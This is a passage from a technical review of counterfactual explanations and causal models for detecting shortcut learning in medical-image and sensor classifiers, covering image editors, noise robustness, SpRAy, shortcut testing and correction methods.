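| Diffusion, guided by effusion score only | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Diffusion, guided by a text description | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| InstructPix2Pix, guided by an instruction | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Diffusion with limits on the other findings | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The first editor is the best on the effusion score alone, but it changed the other findings more than twice as much as the last editor, which penalizes any change in the 14 scores from their original values. Findings more strongly linked to effusion in the data also changed more.

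The exact numbers are doubtful. Zhou defines drift as the average change in a probability, which cannot exceed 1, yet two values in the table are above 1. The same classifier guided the last editor and measured its drift, so edits that merely fooled the classifier would have scored well. As a partial check, two radiology trainees ranked each editor's images by severity. Their ranking matched the intended order best for the last editor, but this does not show that the other findings stayed the same.

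An editor can also change unrelated properties because of how it works. Many diffusion editors use a setting called guidance, which strengthens the match between the image *x* and a description *c*:

*p*_ω(*x* | *c*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)^ω

If *c* means "dense breast tissue, skin markers present", raising ω strengthens both parts, even if the developer only wanted to change the density. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found this with mammograms, where a change in density also produced more of the circular skin markers. They instead use separate exponents for the attributes to change and the attributes to keep:

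*p*(*x*) × *p*(*c*_change | *x*)^ω₁ × *p*(*c*_keep | *x*)^ω₂

To measure this effect on chest X-rays, researchers used classifiers to detect each attribute in the edited images, since exaggerated attributes are easier to detect. When they changed the patient's apparent sex, ordinary guidance raised the AUROC for attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 percentage points, while separate exponents raised it by 0.6. Using separate exponents still requires someone to list and label the attributes to keep.

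*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) confines the edit to a region of interest. Like RadEdit's masks, this restriction does not help when the cue and the disease overlap.

An edit that changes both the marker and the disease can cause a false alarm or hide a classifier's reliance on the marker. Suppose a classifier ignores the marker, and its log-odds fall by 1.0 for each unit of lung opacity removed. If an edit meant to lower the marker by 1.0 also lowers opacity by 0.5, the log-odds fall by 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the classifier uses the marker. If another classifier uses only the marker, an edit meant to remove the disease can lower its prediction by also removing the marker, so the classifier appears to detect the disease.

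Measuring what each edit changed can help. If *w*ₒ and *w*ₘ are the weights of opacity and the marker,

fall in log-odds = *w*ₒ × fall in opacity + *w*ₘ × fall in marker

Suppose one edit lowers opacity by 0.5 and the marker by 1.0, and the log-odds fall by 1.4. Another lowers opacity by 1.0 and the marker by 0.2, and the log-odds fall by 1.18. Solving the two equations gives weights of *w*ₒ = 1.0 for opacity and *w*ₘ = 0.9 for the marker. But if the editor always changes opacity and the marker in the same proportion, every edit gives the same equation multiplied by a constant, and the two weights can't be determined separately, however many edits are made.

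### Counterfactuals that noise reverses

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent in Interventions*, tested whether small disturbances undo counterfactuals for time series. They used three datasets of heart recordings and one on epilepsy, trained a neural network classifier on each, and ran up to four counterfactual algorithms on 100 test recordings per dataset. They added random noise to the original recordings and to the valid counterfactuals, and checked whether the predictions changed. The noise's standard deviation ranged from 0 to 1.2 times the signal's.

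On ECG200, a dataset of short heart recordings in two classes, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo kept their new prediction at a noise level of ε = 0.4. In the same comparisons, more than 65% of the original recordings kept their original prediction even at ε = 1.2. Counterfactuals from AB-CF also lost their new predictions quickly, while those from CoMTE lost them gradually. The table describes the counterfactuals before the researchers added noise, and its ranges cover both directions of change between the classes.

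| Algorithm | Valid counterfactuals out of 100 | Readings left unchanged | Confidence compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSEvo | 90 | 67–85% | 0.37–0.45 lower |
| Native Guide | 72 | 51–64% | 0.22–0.29 lower |
| AB-CF | 60 | 31–67% | 0.19 lower |
| CoMTE | 90 | 0% | About the same |

A search for a small change tends to stop just past the decision threshold, where the model's confidence is low and a slight disturbance can reverse the prediction. CoMTE avoids this by replacing whole channels with those of a real recording from the other class. These recordings have only one channel, so CoMTE replaced the entire signal. The resulting prediction is more stable, but the counterfactual does not show which part of the signal mattered.

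Chukwu and colleagues added noise to finished counterfactuals without repeating the search. Their experiment therefore shows that the new predictions are fragile, but not that a slightly different recording would lead to a different explanation. A developer looking for shortcuts should also check whether the explanation changes. If a cue appears in only some runs of the search, a single run may miss a real shortcut or wrongly flag a harmless property. To check, the developer can repeat the search on many slightly disturbed copies of the input, require a prediction well past the threshold, and see which changes recur.

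The researchers are mainly concerned about counterfactuals being used as clinical advice. Measurements vary, and patients cannot follow instructions exactly, so advice that works only for one precise sequence of readings has little value. In their example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes, eating fewer carbohydrates also affects later glucose readings, but a typical counterfactual changes some readings without adjusting the rest to match. Patients also cannot act on a suggestion to change their heart recording.

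The objection about later readings matters less for shortcut tests, because the developer deliberately changes only the model's input. Chukwu and colleagues themselves distinguish counterfactuals used to find faults in a model from those used to advise patients. Sensitivity to measurement noise is a problem for both.

### When realism hides the shortcut

Plausibility requirements block many meaningless changes, but they can also block the image that would reveal a shortcut. At hospital A in the earlier example, 95% of patients with the disease had the marker, so among them an image without it is 19 times rarer than one with it. If the plausibility penalty is the negative logarithm of an image's probability, erasing the marker raises the penalty by

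ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94

This equals the marker's weight in the best model. The more useful a shortcut is on the training data, the more the penalty discourages the edit that would expose it.

Whether an unusual image is a fair test depends on where the model will be used. Hospital B will have sick patients without the marker, but it will not have X-rays with black rectangles on them. A sensible compromise is to require each part of the image to look real while allowing the parts to occur in new combinations. Zhou distinguishes simulation, which reproduces how findings occur together, from control, which changes one finding and keeps the others fixed. Zhou considers control the relevant goal for finding faults in a model.

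*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, a system that uses an existing vision model to convert an image into a list of numbers. It changes one component, such as hair colour, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, then converts the numbers back into an image. These limits apply to each component separately, so rare combinations remain possible.

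### Measuring whether an edit is meaningful

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with five other methods, using these measures:

- The non-adversarial rate is the share of prediction changes that also occur in a separately trained imitation of the classifier. A related measure, the non-adversarial flip rate, is the share of all original images for which both classifiers change their prediction.
- Diversity is high if two counterfactuals for one image change different properties.
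- Sparsity is high if a counterfactual changes mainly one property.
- Unbiasedness is high if the edits change the classifier's main feature about as often as the classifier relies on it.
- Speed is the number of counterfactuals per second.
- Gain is the improvement in the classifier after retraining on the counterfactuals.

To calculate Gain, the researchers average the classifier's accuracy over every combination of class and cue, so that rare combinations count equally. If *A* is this average,

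Gain = 100 × (*A*_after − *A*_before)/(1 − *A*_before)

For example, an improvement from 60% to 74% removes 35% of the remaining error, so the Gain is 35.

The measures can rank methods differently. In one test, a classifier had learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which hair colour was strongly associated with sex. An older method called SCE had a higher non-adversarial flip rate than DiDAE (96.5% against 58.9%) but a lower Gain (23.4 against 35.5). SCE often added masks and textures to the faces. Bender and colleagues warn that a meaningless pattern can fool both classifiers, so the imitation check does not catch every adversarial change.

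Another test used tissue images from different hospitals, with training data in which the hospital perfectly predicted whether there was a tumour. DiDAE's Gain averaged 35.0 over four runs (standard deviation 10.0), while SCE's was 22.2 in a single run, so the difference is uncertain.

Gain is useful for comparing methods but impractical as a check before deployment, because it requires real images in which the cue and the disease vary independently, and a developer with such images could measure the shortcut directly. These experiments also required an unbiased classifier to judge the edits.

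The hair classifier used both hair colour and sex, so changing one left the other as evidence for the original class. As a result, the prediction changed about half the time. A targeted test avoids this problem by measuring how much the score changes.

DiDAE can also search a large set of components for the ones a classifier uses. It counts an edit only if the finished image changes the real classifier's prediction and the vision model confirms that the intended component changed. In a test where water jets were planted as a cue for fireboats, edits to one component that looked unrelated seemed to change 309 predictions before DiDAE generated the images, but only 4 passed the full check. For water jets, 92 of 444 edits passed.

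### Controls for a targeted test

A control edit should use the same editor and change about as many pixels by about as much as the real edit, but leave the suspected cue and the signs of disease unchanged. The developer subtracts the control edit's average effect from the real edit's effect. This guards against mistaking the model's response to traces left by the editor for a response to the cue. It doesn't help if the real edit also changes the signs of disease, because the control edit leaves them unchanged.

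A reference model can help separate the effect of the cue from the effects of other changes introduced by the edit. The developer trains the same type of network on data without the cue, or with the cue equally common in sick and healthy patients, as in Weng and colleagues' balanced training set, and then tests both models on the same edited images. If removing a pacemaker lowers the prediction by 0.30 in the model under test and 0.12 in the reference model, the edit probably changed something besides the pacemaker, and only the remaining 0.18 is evidence of a shortcut. When the cue accompanies the disease in all the available data, the developer cannot train a reference model without first removing the cue from the images.

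Another control is to weaken the cue in steps. If a model relies on a text marker, its output should usually change more as the marker fades. A large jump in output after an invisible change suggests an adversarial example. But a smooth response does not prove that the edit changed only the cue. In Zhou's comparison, the editor with the smoothest rise in effusion also changed the other findings substantially.

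The most direct way to check an editor is to use a pair of real images, such as X-rays of the same patient shortly before and after doctors implant a pacemaker. The developer can digitally remove the pacemaker from the later image, then check how closely the result matches the earlier image and whether the model makes the same prediction for both. Such pairs are often unavailable. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), which tests editors on chest X-rays, has no record of the true effects, so it relies on separately trained predictors. Xia and colleagues reverse each edit and measure how closely the result matches the original image. This method doesn't need pairs, but an editor that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

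Real pairs of X-rays also differ in posture, exposure and the patient's health. The developer therefore needs repeat X-rays of patients who did not receive a pacemaker, to see how much these differences alone change the predictions.

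## What causal models add to counterfactual explanations

A causal model lets a developer calculate the effects of a change in the world instead of changing only the predictive model's input. This can expose a shortcut that affects several measurements at once and clear a sound model that a simpler test would flag. But if the search for counterfactuals may change only the true causes of the outcome, it can miss a shortcut.

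### Pearl's three steps

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable:

*x*ₖ = *f*ₖ(paₖ, *u*ₖ)

Here paₖ stands for the variable's direct causes, often called its parents, and *u*ₖ is noise, meaning every other influence on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to use such equations to work out what would have happened to one particular patient or machine:

1. Infer the noise values that explain the observations.
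2. Change a cause by replacing its equation with a chosen value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on that cause, using the same noise values.

Consider a machine with two sensors, where

vibration = wear + 0.5 × load

temperature = load

An alarm sounds if vibration plus temperature exceeds 3. Wear makes the machine fail. Load is a spurious cue because the most worn machines in the training data happened to do the heaviest work.

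Both sensors read 2, so the alarm sounds. Nothing in the model causes wear or load, so they serve as the noise terms. The temperature gives a load of 2, and subtracting half the load from the vibration gives a wear of 1. The table shows three changes, each just enough to silence the alarm.

| What changes | Load | Wear | Vibration | Temperature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
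| Temperature reading only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Load | 4/3 | 1 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 3 |
| Wear | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Lowering only the temperature reading is an input change, and it shows that the alarm uses temperature. But this machine, with a wear of 1, could not produce the new readings, because a temperature of 1 means a load of 1, which would give a vibration of 1.5. The equations are needed to see that the new readings fit a machine with a wear of 1.5, so the alarm has turned off for a more worn machine.

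Lowering the load to 4/3 is a change in the world. Both readings fall and the alarm stops, although the machine is as worn as before. Putting the equations together gives

vibration + temperature = wear + 1.5 × load

The alarm therefore weights load 1.5 times as heavily as wear. It sounds for a brand-new machine at any load above 2, and stays silent for a machine with a wear of 2 at any load below 2/3.

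If the search is allowed to change only wear, the true cause of failure, it must reduce wear to 0 to silence the alarm. The explanation is then that the alarm would not have sounded if the machine had no wear. An engineer would probably accept this but learn nothing about load, because the only hint is that wear has to fall all the way to 0.

### A sound alarm that also uses temperature

Using temperature is not a fault in itself. A second alarm sounds if

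vibration − 0.5 × temperature

exceeds 0.8. This difference equals the wear exactly, because subtracting half the temperature removes the effect of the load. For the machine in the example it is 1, so the second alarm sounds too.

Raising only the temperature reading to 2.5 reduces the difference to 0.75 and turns off the alarm. A targeted test of temperature would therefore find a clear effect, and a developer might reject an alarm that measures only wear. Changing the load to 4/3 instead gives a difference of 5/3 − 2/3 = 1, the same as before. A test based on load therefore correctly flags the first alarm and clears the second.

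On X-rays, including the causal effects of an edit can instead make the test misleading. A causal editor that removes a collapsed lung also removes the chest drain that treats it, so a classifier that detects only drains would seem to detect the disease. If the editor simulates taking the drain out of the patient, the lung might look more collapsed, because the drain helps it re-expand, and the two changes could push the prediction in opposite directions. A test for reliance on the drain therefore needs an input change, which erases the drain from the image and leaves the lung as it was.

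A causal model therefore helps an audit if it lets the suspected cue change while keeping the true signs of the condition the same, but it hides the problem if it keeps the cue fixed.

### A method that protects spurious factors

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present CECAS, a method that deliberately keeps spurious factors fixed, much like the search in which only wear could change. They acknowledge that a model may rely on these factors, but consider changes to them uninformative to readers of the explanation.

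CECAS uses an autoencoder to divide the classifier's internal representation of an image into causal and spurious factors. It then trains a second, small classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors alone. While searching for a counterfactual, CECAS penalizes any change in the second classifier's output. A diffusion model removes meaningless noise, and a final step restores the parts of the image that did not need to change.

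The resulting images score well on the usual measures. On photographs of faces, CECAS reversed 98% of a smile classifier's predictions, compared with 78% for an earlier method, ACE, and its images were more realistic. But as Qiao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the share of reversed predictions fell steadily. They conclude that many of the reversals under a weak penalty had depended on spurious shortcuts.

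That fall is the paper's most interesting result for an audit. A developer could run the search with and without the penalty and treat a large difference as a warning. But any extra restriction makes a search harder, so the developer should also try a penalty on factors unrelated to the label.

In one comparison, ACE gave some young women dark patches on the chin when it made them look older. Qiao and colleagues attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men, and count their absence from CECAS's images as an improvement. The patches could have come from ACE itself, but they could also have been evidence that the classifier treats beards as a sign of age. In that case, the penalty made the images look better but removed evidence of a spurious correlation.

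CECAS also has to separate spurious factors from causal ones without labels for either. It assumes that the two are independent, which is false in the data where shortcuts arise. At hospital A in the earlier example, the marker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, so the autoencoder could easily classify it as causal. Qiao and colleagues tested CECAS on faces, driving scenes and animals, but not on medical images or machine data.

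### Advice for people and explanations of models

Researchers disagree about whether explanations need a causal model, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, are concerned with advice. In their example, a bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. An ordinary counterfactual would raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000.

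Suppose, however, that applicants save 30% of their salary. This applicant's balance is then 0.3 × $75,000 plus $2,500, where the $2,500 is the noise from the first of Pearl's steps. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance rises to $28,000 and the total reaches $225,000, so the applicant needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000.

Advice can also fail if it ignores how changing one feature affects others. A model might predict a better rice harvest at a higher altitude, but moving the field uphill also makes it colder, which could cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that following an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect the others. For 50 people a credit model had rated as risky, they calculated that ordinary counterfactuals required 39% more effort than causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another.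 These figures depend on a causal graph they assumed and linear equations they fitted to the data.

Despite their criticism, Karimi and colleagues write that ordinary counterfactuals still hold promise for audits that examine data or check whether a model is robust or fair.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that explaining a model requires only changes to its inputs. They distinguish the true features of a patient or machine from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The true features may affect each other in complicated ways, but anyone can change one of the numbers without changing the rest. The only causal fact needed is that the inputs determine the output.

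Janzing and colleagues write about SHAP, a feature attribution method, but the same question arises for counterfactuals. To measure how much a feature matters, SHAP compares predictions with and without it, so it needs substitute values for the features it leaves out. It can draw them from the whole dataset, or only from cases that resemble the present one in the features it keeps. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proposed the second option in theory but used the first as an approximation. Later researchers tried to bring the software closer to the theory, and Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake.

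They illustrate the problem with two features that are always equal, each 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The model returns the first feature's value and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Drawing substitute values from the whole dataset gives the first feature all the credit, 0.5, and the second none. Drawing them from matching cases gives each feature 0.25. If the first feature were a sign of lung disease and the second a hospital's marker, drawing from matching cases would wrongly suggest that the model uses the marker.

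Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated data and on recordings of human movement, in which substitutes from the whole dataset gave more accurate scores. These experiments add little to the argument because they used linear models and defined a feature's true importance as its weight times its distance from the average. Changing one input at a time gives exactly that value, so the other approach could hardly have been more accurate.

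Counterfactuals that ignore dependencies in the data can contain unnatural combinations of values, which can push a model into regions where its output means little. Many methods impose plausibility constraints for this reason. Respecting dependencies can also reveal proxies. A chest X-ray classifier has no input called "hospital", but its predictions may still differ between hospitals because many parts of the image reflect where it was taken. Changing those parts one at a time could miss this difference.

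A difference between hospitals does not prove that a classifier uses the hospital, because the patients may differ as well. Janzing and colleagues have the stronger case for detecting shortcuts, since respecting the dependency between the cue and the disease keeps them together when the developer needs to separate them. Their approach identifies which inputs a model uses but not whether it uses them sensibly. It would show that both alarms in the example use temperature, but the developer would need to know how load affects the sensors to tell that the second alarm is sound.

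*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also starts from the classifier, building image changes from the evidence that causes it to reach a diagnosis, without a separate generative model. With a generative editor, it can be hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the editor learned about normal images. The paper argues that, for an audit, an image close to the original that the classifier accepts can be more informative than the most realistic one. "Causal" here refers to the causes of the classifier's output, not of the disease.

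### Causal image editors

An image editor can also follow Pearl's three steps. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, treat an image as the effect of a few recorded attributes plus noise. Their editor first infers the noise, which represents whatever the attributes do not explain, such as the shape of a patient's ribs. It then changes an attribute, updates any others that depend on it, and produces a new image with the same noise.

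For a single pixel, suppose the editor predicts a brightness of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the real value is 0.45. The noise is (0.45 − 0.40)/0.05 = 1. If the editor predicts 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.04 after the change, the new value is 0.30 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.34, which is still one standard deviation above the prediction. The editor also infers a more general description of the image in much the same way, but several descriptions may explain one image equally well.

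The method assumes that the noise terms are independent, which rules out unrecorded common causes. Hospital data can easily violate this assumption. Very ill patients are more likely to have a front-to-back X-ray, and their lungs also look worse. If the data doesn't record how ill they were, the editor can learn that the direction of the beam makes lungs look worse. Changing the direction to front-to-back would then add signs of illness to the image, and a sound classifier would seem to depend on the direction.

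Researchers check causal editors as they do other editors, by reversing the edits and using separate predictors. They also confirm that an edit that changes nothing returns the original image. An editor that had learned the wrong effect of beam direction could still pass these checks, because the predictors learn from the same data as the editor.

Xing and colleagues tested classifiers for fluid around the lungs by editing images to reverse the apparent beam direction. They checked their editor with two separate predictors. One recognised the new direction in 99.6% of edited images, but the other, which predicts fluid, agreed with the patient's original label in only 72.6%. Agreement ranged from 70.6% to 76.2% for the three other editors in the comparison, so the problem is not specific to this one. The fluid predictor presumably makes mistakes on real images too, so the edits do not explain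 every disagreement.

This matters for the shortcut test, which counted how often a classifier changed its answer about fluid. If some edits added or removed fluid, even an unbiased classifier would have changed some answers, which could explain part of the 11% at the lowest level of bias. It would not explain the rise to 47% well, unless the biased classifiers were also more sensitive to changes in the fluid.

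### Causal methods for sensor data

For sensor data, recent methods often learn the causal structure instead of asking an expert for it. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents TimePNS, which looks for the parts of a signal that a classifier's prediction depends on. A part is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only that part remains, and necessary if the prediction changes when that part is gone.

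Ma and colleagues give the example of a heart attack on an electrocardiogram. One section of the trace rises in some leads, and a matching section falls in the opposite leads. Either section may be enough for the diagnosis, but if the classifier relies mainly on the rise, only removing the rise changes its answer.

TimePNS describes the signal with a smaller set of hidden factors and learns how each depends on the others and on earlier values. It infers the noise, changes one factor, works out the later effects and converts the result back into a signal. The fall in the classifier's confidence measures how necessary that factor was.

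TimePNS ranked the important parts better than six other methods on three artificial datasets where those parts were known. Its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86, compared with 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83 for the best alternative on each. But at least one other method had higher recall on every dataset, meaning it found more of the important parts. An audit should give recall a lot of weight, because a missed part could be the shortcut.

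Ma and colleagues say that TimePNS suppresses "spurious" parts of a signal, meaning parts the classifier does not need. Unlike CECAS, it should keep a shortcut that the classifier depends on. However, it could underestimate the shortcut's importance when there is plenty of other evidence. Suppose the log-odds of a fault are 6.0 and a shortcut contributes 2.9 of that. Removing the shortcut lowers the predicted probability only from 99.8% to 95.7%, so it looks almost unnecessary. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid this problem. None of the datasets contained a planted shortcut or came from maintenance.

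In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) also change learned properties of a signal and measure the average effect on a model's output. They prove that if their edited signals are accurate enough, the method ranks the effects of two changes correctly. As in the work of Janzing and colleagues, these are effects on the model, so a large effect does not show that a property causes the fault.

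Testing whether a method correctly predicts the effects of changes in the world requires data in which the true effects are known. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) generates such data by simulating systems with and without an intervention. In one of its four collections, both simulations use the same noise, so the difference between them is a true counterfactual for that run. The other three use different noise for each simulation, so the two runs also differ for reasons besides the intervention.

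The results show how hard the task is. Thumm and colleagues trained two identical networks, one with examples of interventions and one without. On a collection covering eight causal structures, the network trained on interventions predicted the direction of the effect correctly 66% of the time, and the other 57%. Using the average of earlier values as the prediction scored 67%. On the collection with true counterfactuals, the two networks scored 51% and 49%, but neither had trained on systems of that kind.

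They also applied the approach to fan speed in a real wind tunnel after a sudden change at the intake. The network's typical error was 661, about half the 1,265 from assuming that the speed would stay the same. But the average correlation between the predicted and actual fluctuations was only 0.12, so the network predicted roughly the right level but not the shape of the signal. A counterfactual for a bearing needs the shape, because a fault shows in the timing of the impacts.

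DoTime's data could be used to test explanations of classifiers, although DoTime does not do this itself. In one of the eight structures, a common cause makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. A developer could train a classifier on data from this structure and check whether its counterfactuals expose the spurious cue.

### Where the causal graph comes from

All these methods require a graph of what causes what. Usually experts draw the graph or researchers assume one, because observational data rarely show which graph is correct. In the example, vibration always equals 1 + 0.5 × temperature among machines with a wear of 1. This fits the original graph, in which load causes both, but also a graph in which load heats the machine and the heat loosens its parts, which then vibrate.

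Both graphs give the same result for a change in load, but they give different results if the machine is cooled to 4/3 while the load stays at 2. If load causes the vibration directly, the vibration remains at 2, the total is about 3.3 and the alarm still sounds. If heat causes it, the vibration falls to 5/3 and the alarm stops. Cooling the machine with a fan would show which graph is right, which no amount of ordinary operating data could do.

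The graph also affects whether load counts as a spurious cue. If heavy loads wear machines out over several months, high load is a real warning of later failure, and an alarm that responds to it may be working correctly.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows that even when the causal graph is correct, two sets of equations can agree on every observation and every experiment and still give different counterfactuals for an individual. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a sensor shows a random whole number from 0 to 10, whether a switch is on or off. In one model, turning the switch off would have left the number unchanged, while in the other it would have changed each number *u* to 10 − *u*. Both models predict the same distribution of numbers for each switch position. But if the switch was on and the sensor showed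 0, the first model implies that it would have shown 0 with the switch off, and the second implies 10.

Nobody can observe the same moment with the switch both on and off, so no experiment can show which of the two models is correct. Karimi and colleagues either average over many plausible equations or estimate the average effect for similar people. Both approaches assume that the graph is known.

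This uncertainty is more serious for advice to one person than for an audit, which can average over many cases. To audit the alarm, the plant needs to know how often the alarm would stop if the load fell. It can find out by lowering the load on real machines for an hour and recording the sensor readings. A hospital cannot adjust the severity of its patients' illness to see how their X-rays change, so it has to rely on the graph.

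## Counterfactual tests among other checks before deployment

A counterfactual test depends on an image editor, a search algorithm or a causal graph, and any of these can mislead. Testing a model on patients from another hospital, or on machines kept out of the training data, directly measures how well it works on them. Counterfactuals help most when such data are missing, or when a model has failed and the developer wants to know why.

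### What each check needs

In the table, a counterexample is a real case where the cue and the outcome do not match, such as a collapsed lung without a chest drain.

| Check | Main requirement | Works if the cue is unknown? | Works with few counterexamples? | Works without a second site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Labelled cases from new sites or machines | Yes, if the cue behaves differently there | Yes, if the new site has more | No |
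| Scores by subgroup | Labels for the outcome and the cue | No | No | Yes |
| Clustering of attribution maps | Access to the model, and a person to interpret the clusters | Sometimes | Unreliably | Yes |
| Retraining with more or less of the cue encoded | Labels for the cue, and the ability to retrain | No | Unreliably | Yes |
| Targeted edits | An editor that can change the cue alone | No | Yes | Yes |
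| Open-ended counterfactual search | An editor, and a person to interpret the changes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

External validation can expose a shortcut that nobody thought of, because the score falls whatever the cause. It misses shortcuts that work equally well at the new site, and a low score doesn't show which cue the model relied on. It also takes a lot of data. If 1% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 10,000 labelled X-rays to get 100 that show it.

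Scoring a model by subgroup takes less work, but the scores are precise only if there are enough counterexamples. Suppose a model detects 14 of 20 collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. The detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 140 out of 200, it would run from about 63% to 76%.

### Clustering attribution maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) can reveal cues that nobody has named in advance. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. The first step is to make an attribution map for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. An algorithm passes the model's output back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs to each layer, until every pixel *p* has a score *R*ₚ. The scores add up to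 the output:

*f*(*x*) = Σₚ *R*ₚ

SpRAy then groups similar maps into clusters. The model probably used similar evidence for all the images in a cluster, so a person needs to look at only a few from each.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier's maps for photographs of horses and found four clusters. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a source tag in the corner of the image in the other two. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. To confirm that the classifier relied on it, the researchers cut out the tag, which weakened the prediction, and pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also showed that another classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which the researchers had missed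 when they examined the maps by eye.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster reflects valid or spurious behaviour. Attribution maps often don't show which it is. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Accuracy rose from 71% to 82% when software first removed everything outside the brain. It was still 78% to 82% when the stripped scans were reduced to pure black and white, which discards most of the brain's texture.

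The maps highlighted the outline of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a shortcut created by the skull-stripping software. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline could also reflect the disease itself. Processing the same scans with a different skull-stripping program and comparing the predictions would help distinguish the two explanations.

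### Varying how strongly a model encodes a cue

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) retrained a model many times, varying how much information about the patient's age it contained. Age is harder to judge as a possible shortcut than a pacemaker because age affects the risk of many diseases. The researchers therefore counted age as a shortcut only if using it made the model less fair without making it much more accurate.

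Their networks predicted both the disease and the patient's age from the same internal features. One setting controlled whether training strengthened or suppressed the age information in those features. To measure this information, the researchers froze the features and trained a simple model to predict age from them. They also measured how strongly the disease model's error rates varied with age. If models that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates, the test indicates a shortcut.

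Brown and colleagues trained 125 models per dataset. For fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the inequality in error rates was −0.22, which indicates a weak shortcut. When they selected training data in which patients with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than the others, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. With balanced ages, it was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

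The amount of age information in a model did not, on its own, reliably predict how much the model's performance varied with age. Among models that predicted age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% per decade after training on biased data.

In a separate test on skin photographs, performance at recognising acne varied by up to 53% per decade, but the correlation with age information was not significant (−0.18, *P* = 0.07). Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of this variation, but this is uncertain because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the first test.

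The method requires the patients' ages and the ability to retrain the model, so a hospital can't use it on a finished product. It also tests the training procedure, while the hospital needs to know about one particular model.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 detectors that examine only the list of numbers a model computes for each image. Three raised a false alarm every time on artificial data with no hidden signal. On chest X-rays, simple linear detectors found information about patients' sex but missed information about race that other detectors reported. The paper also warns that a model may encode an attribute without relying on it. A targeted edit to the image measures reliance more directly than these detectors do.

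### Five ways to correct a model

Once developers have found a shortcut, they need to correct the model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods on small datasets with very few counterexamples.

| Dataset | What the model should detect | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
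| Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in tissue images | The hospital's colour cast |
| Follicles | Growth stage of follicles in rat ovaries | Size of the follicle |

The correlation in the follicle data was natural. About 80% of growing follicles were large, compared with 17% of those at the earlier stage. The researchers made two versions of each of the other datasets. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, the shares were 50% and 2%.

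Each of these versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, which developers use to choose between models. Any combination of class and cue that broke the pattern appeared in eight training images and two validation images. Testing on the validation images did not reveal the problem. The uncorrected model for symmetric Camelyon17 was 99% accurate on them but 55.3% accurate on test images in which all four combinations were equally common.

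Delzer and Bender compared these methods:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from each combination.
- Group-DRO concentrates training on the combination with the highest error.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
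- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds corrected counterfactuals to the training data.

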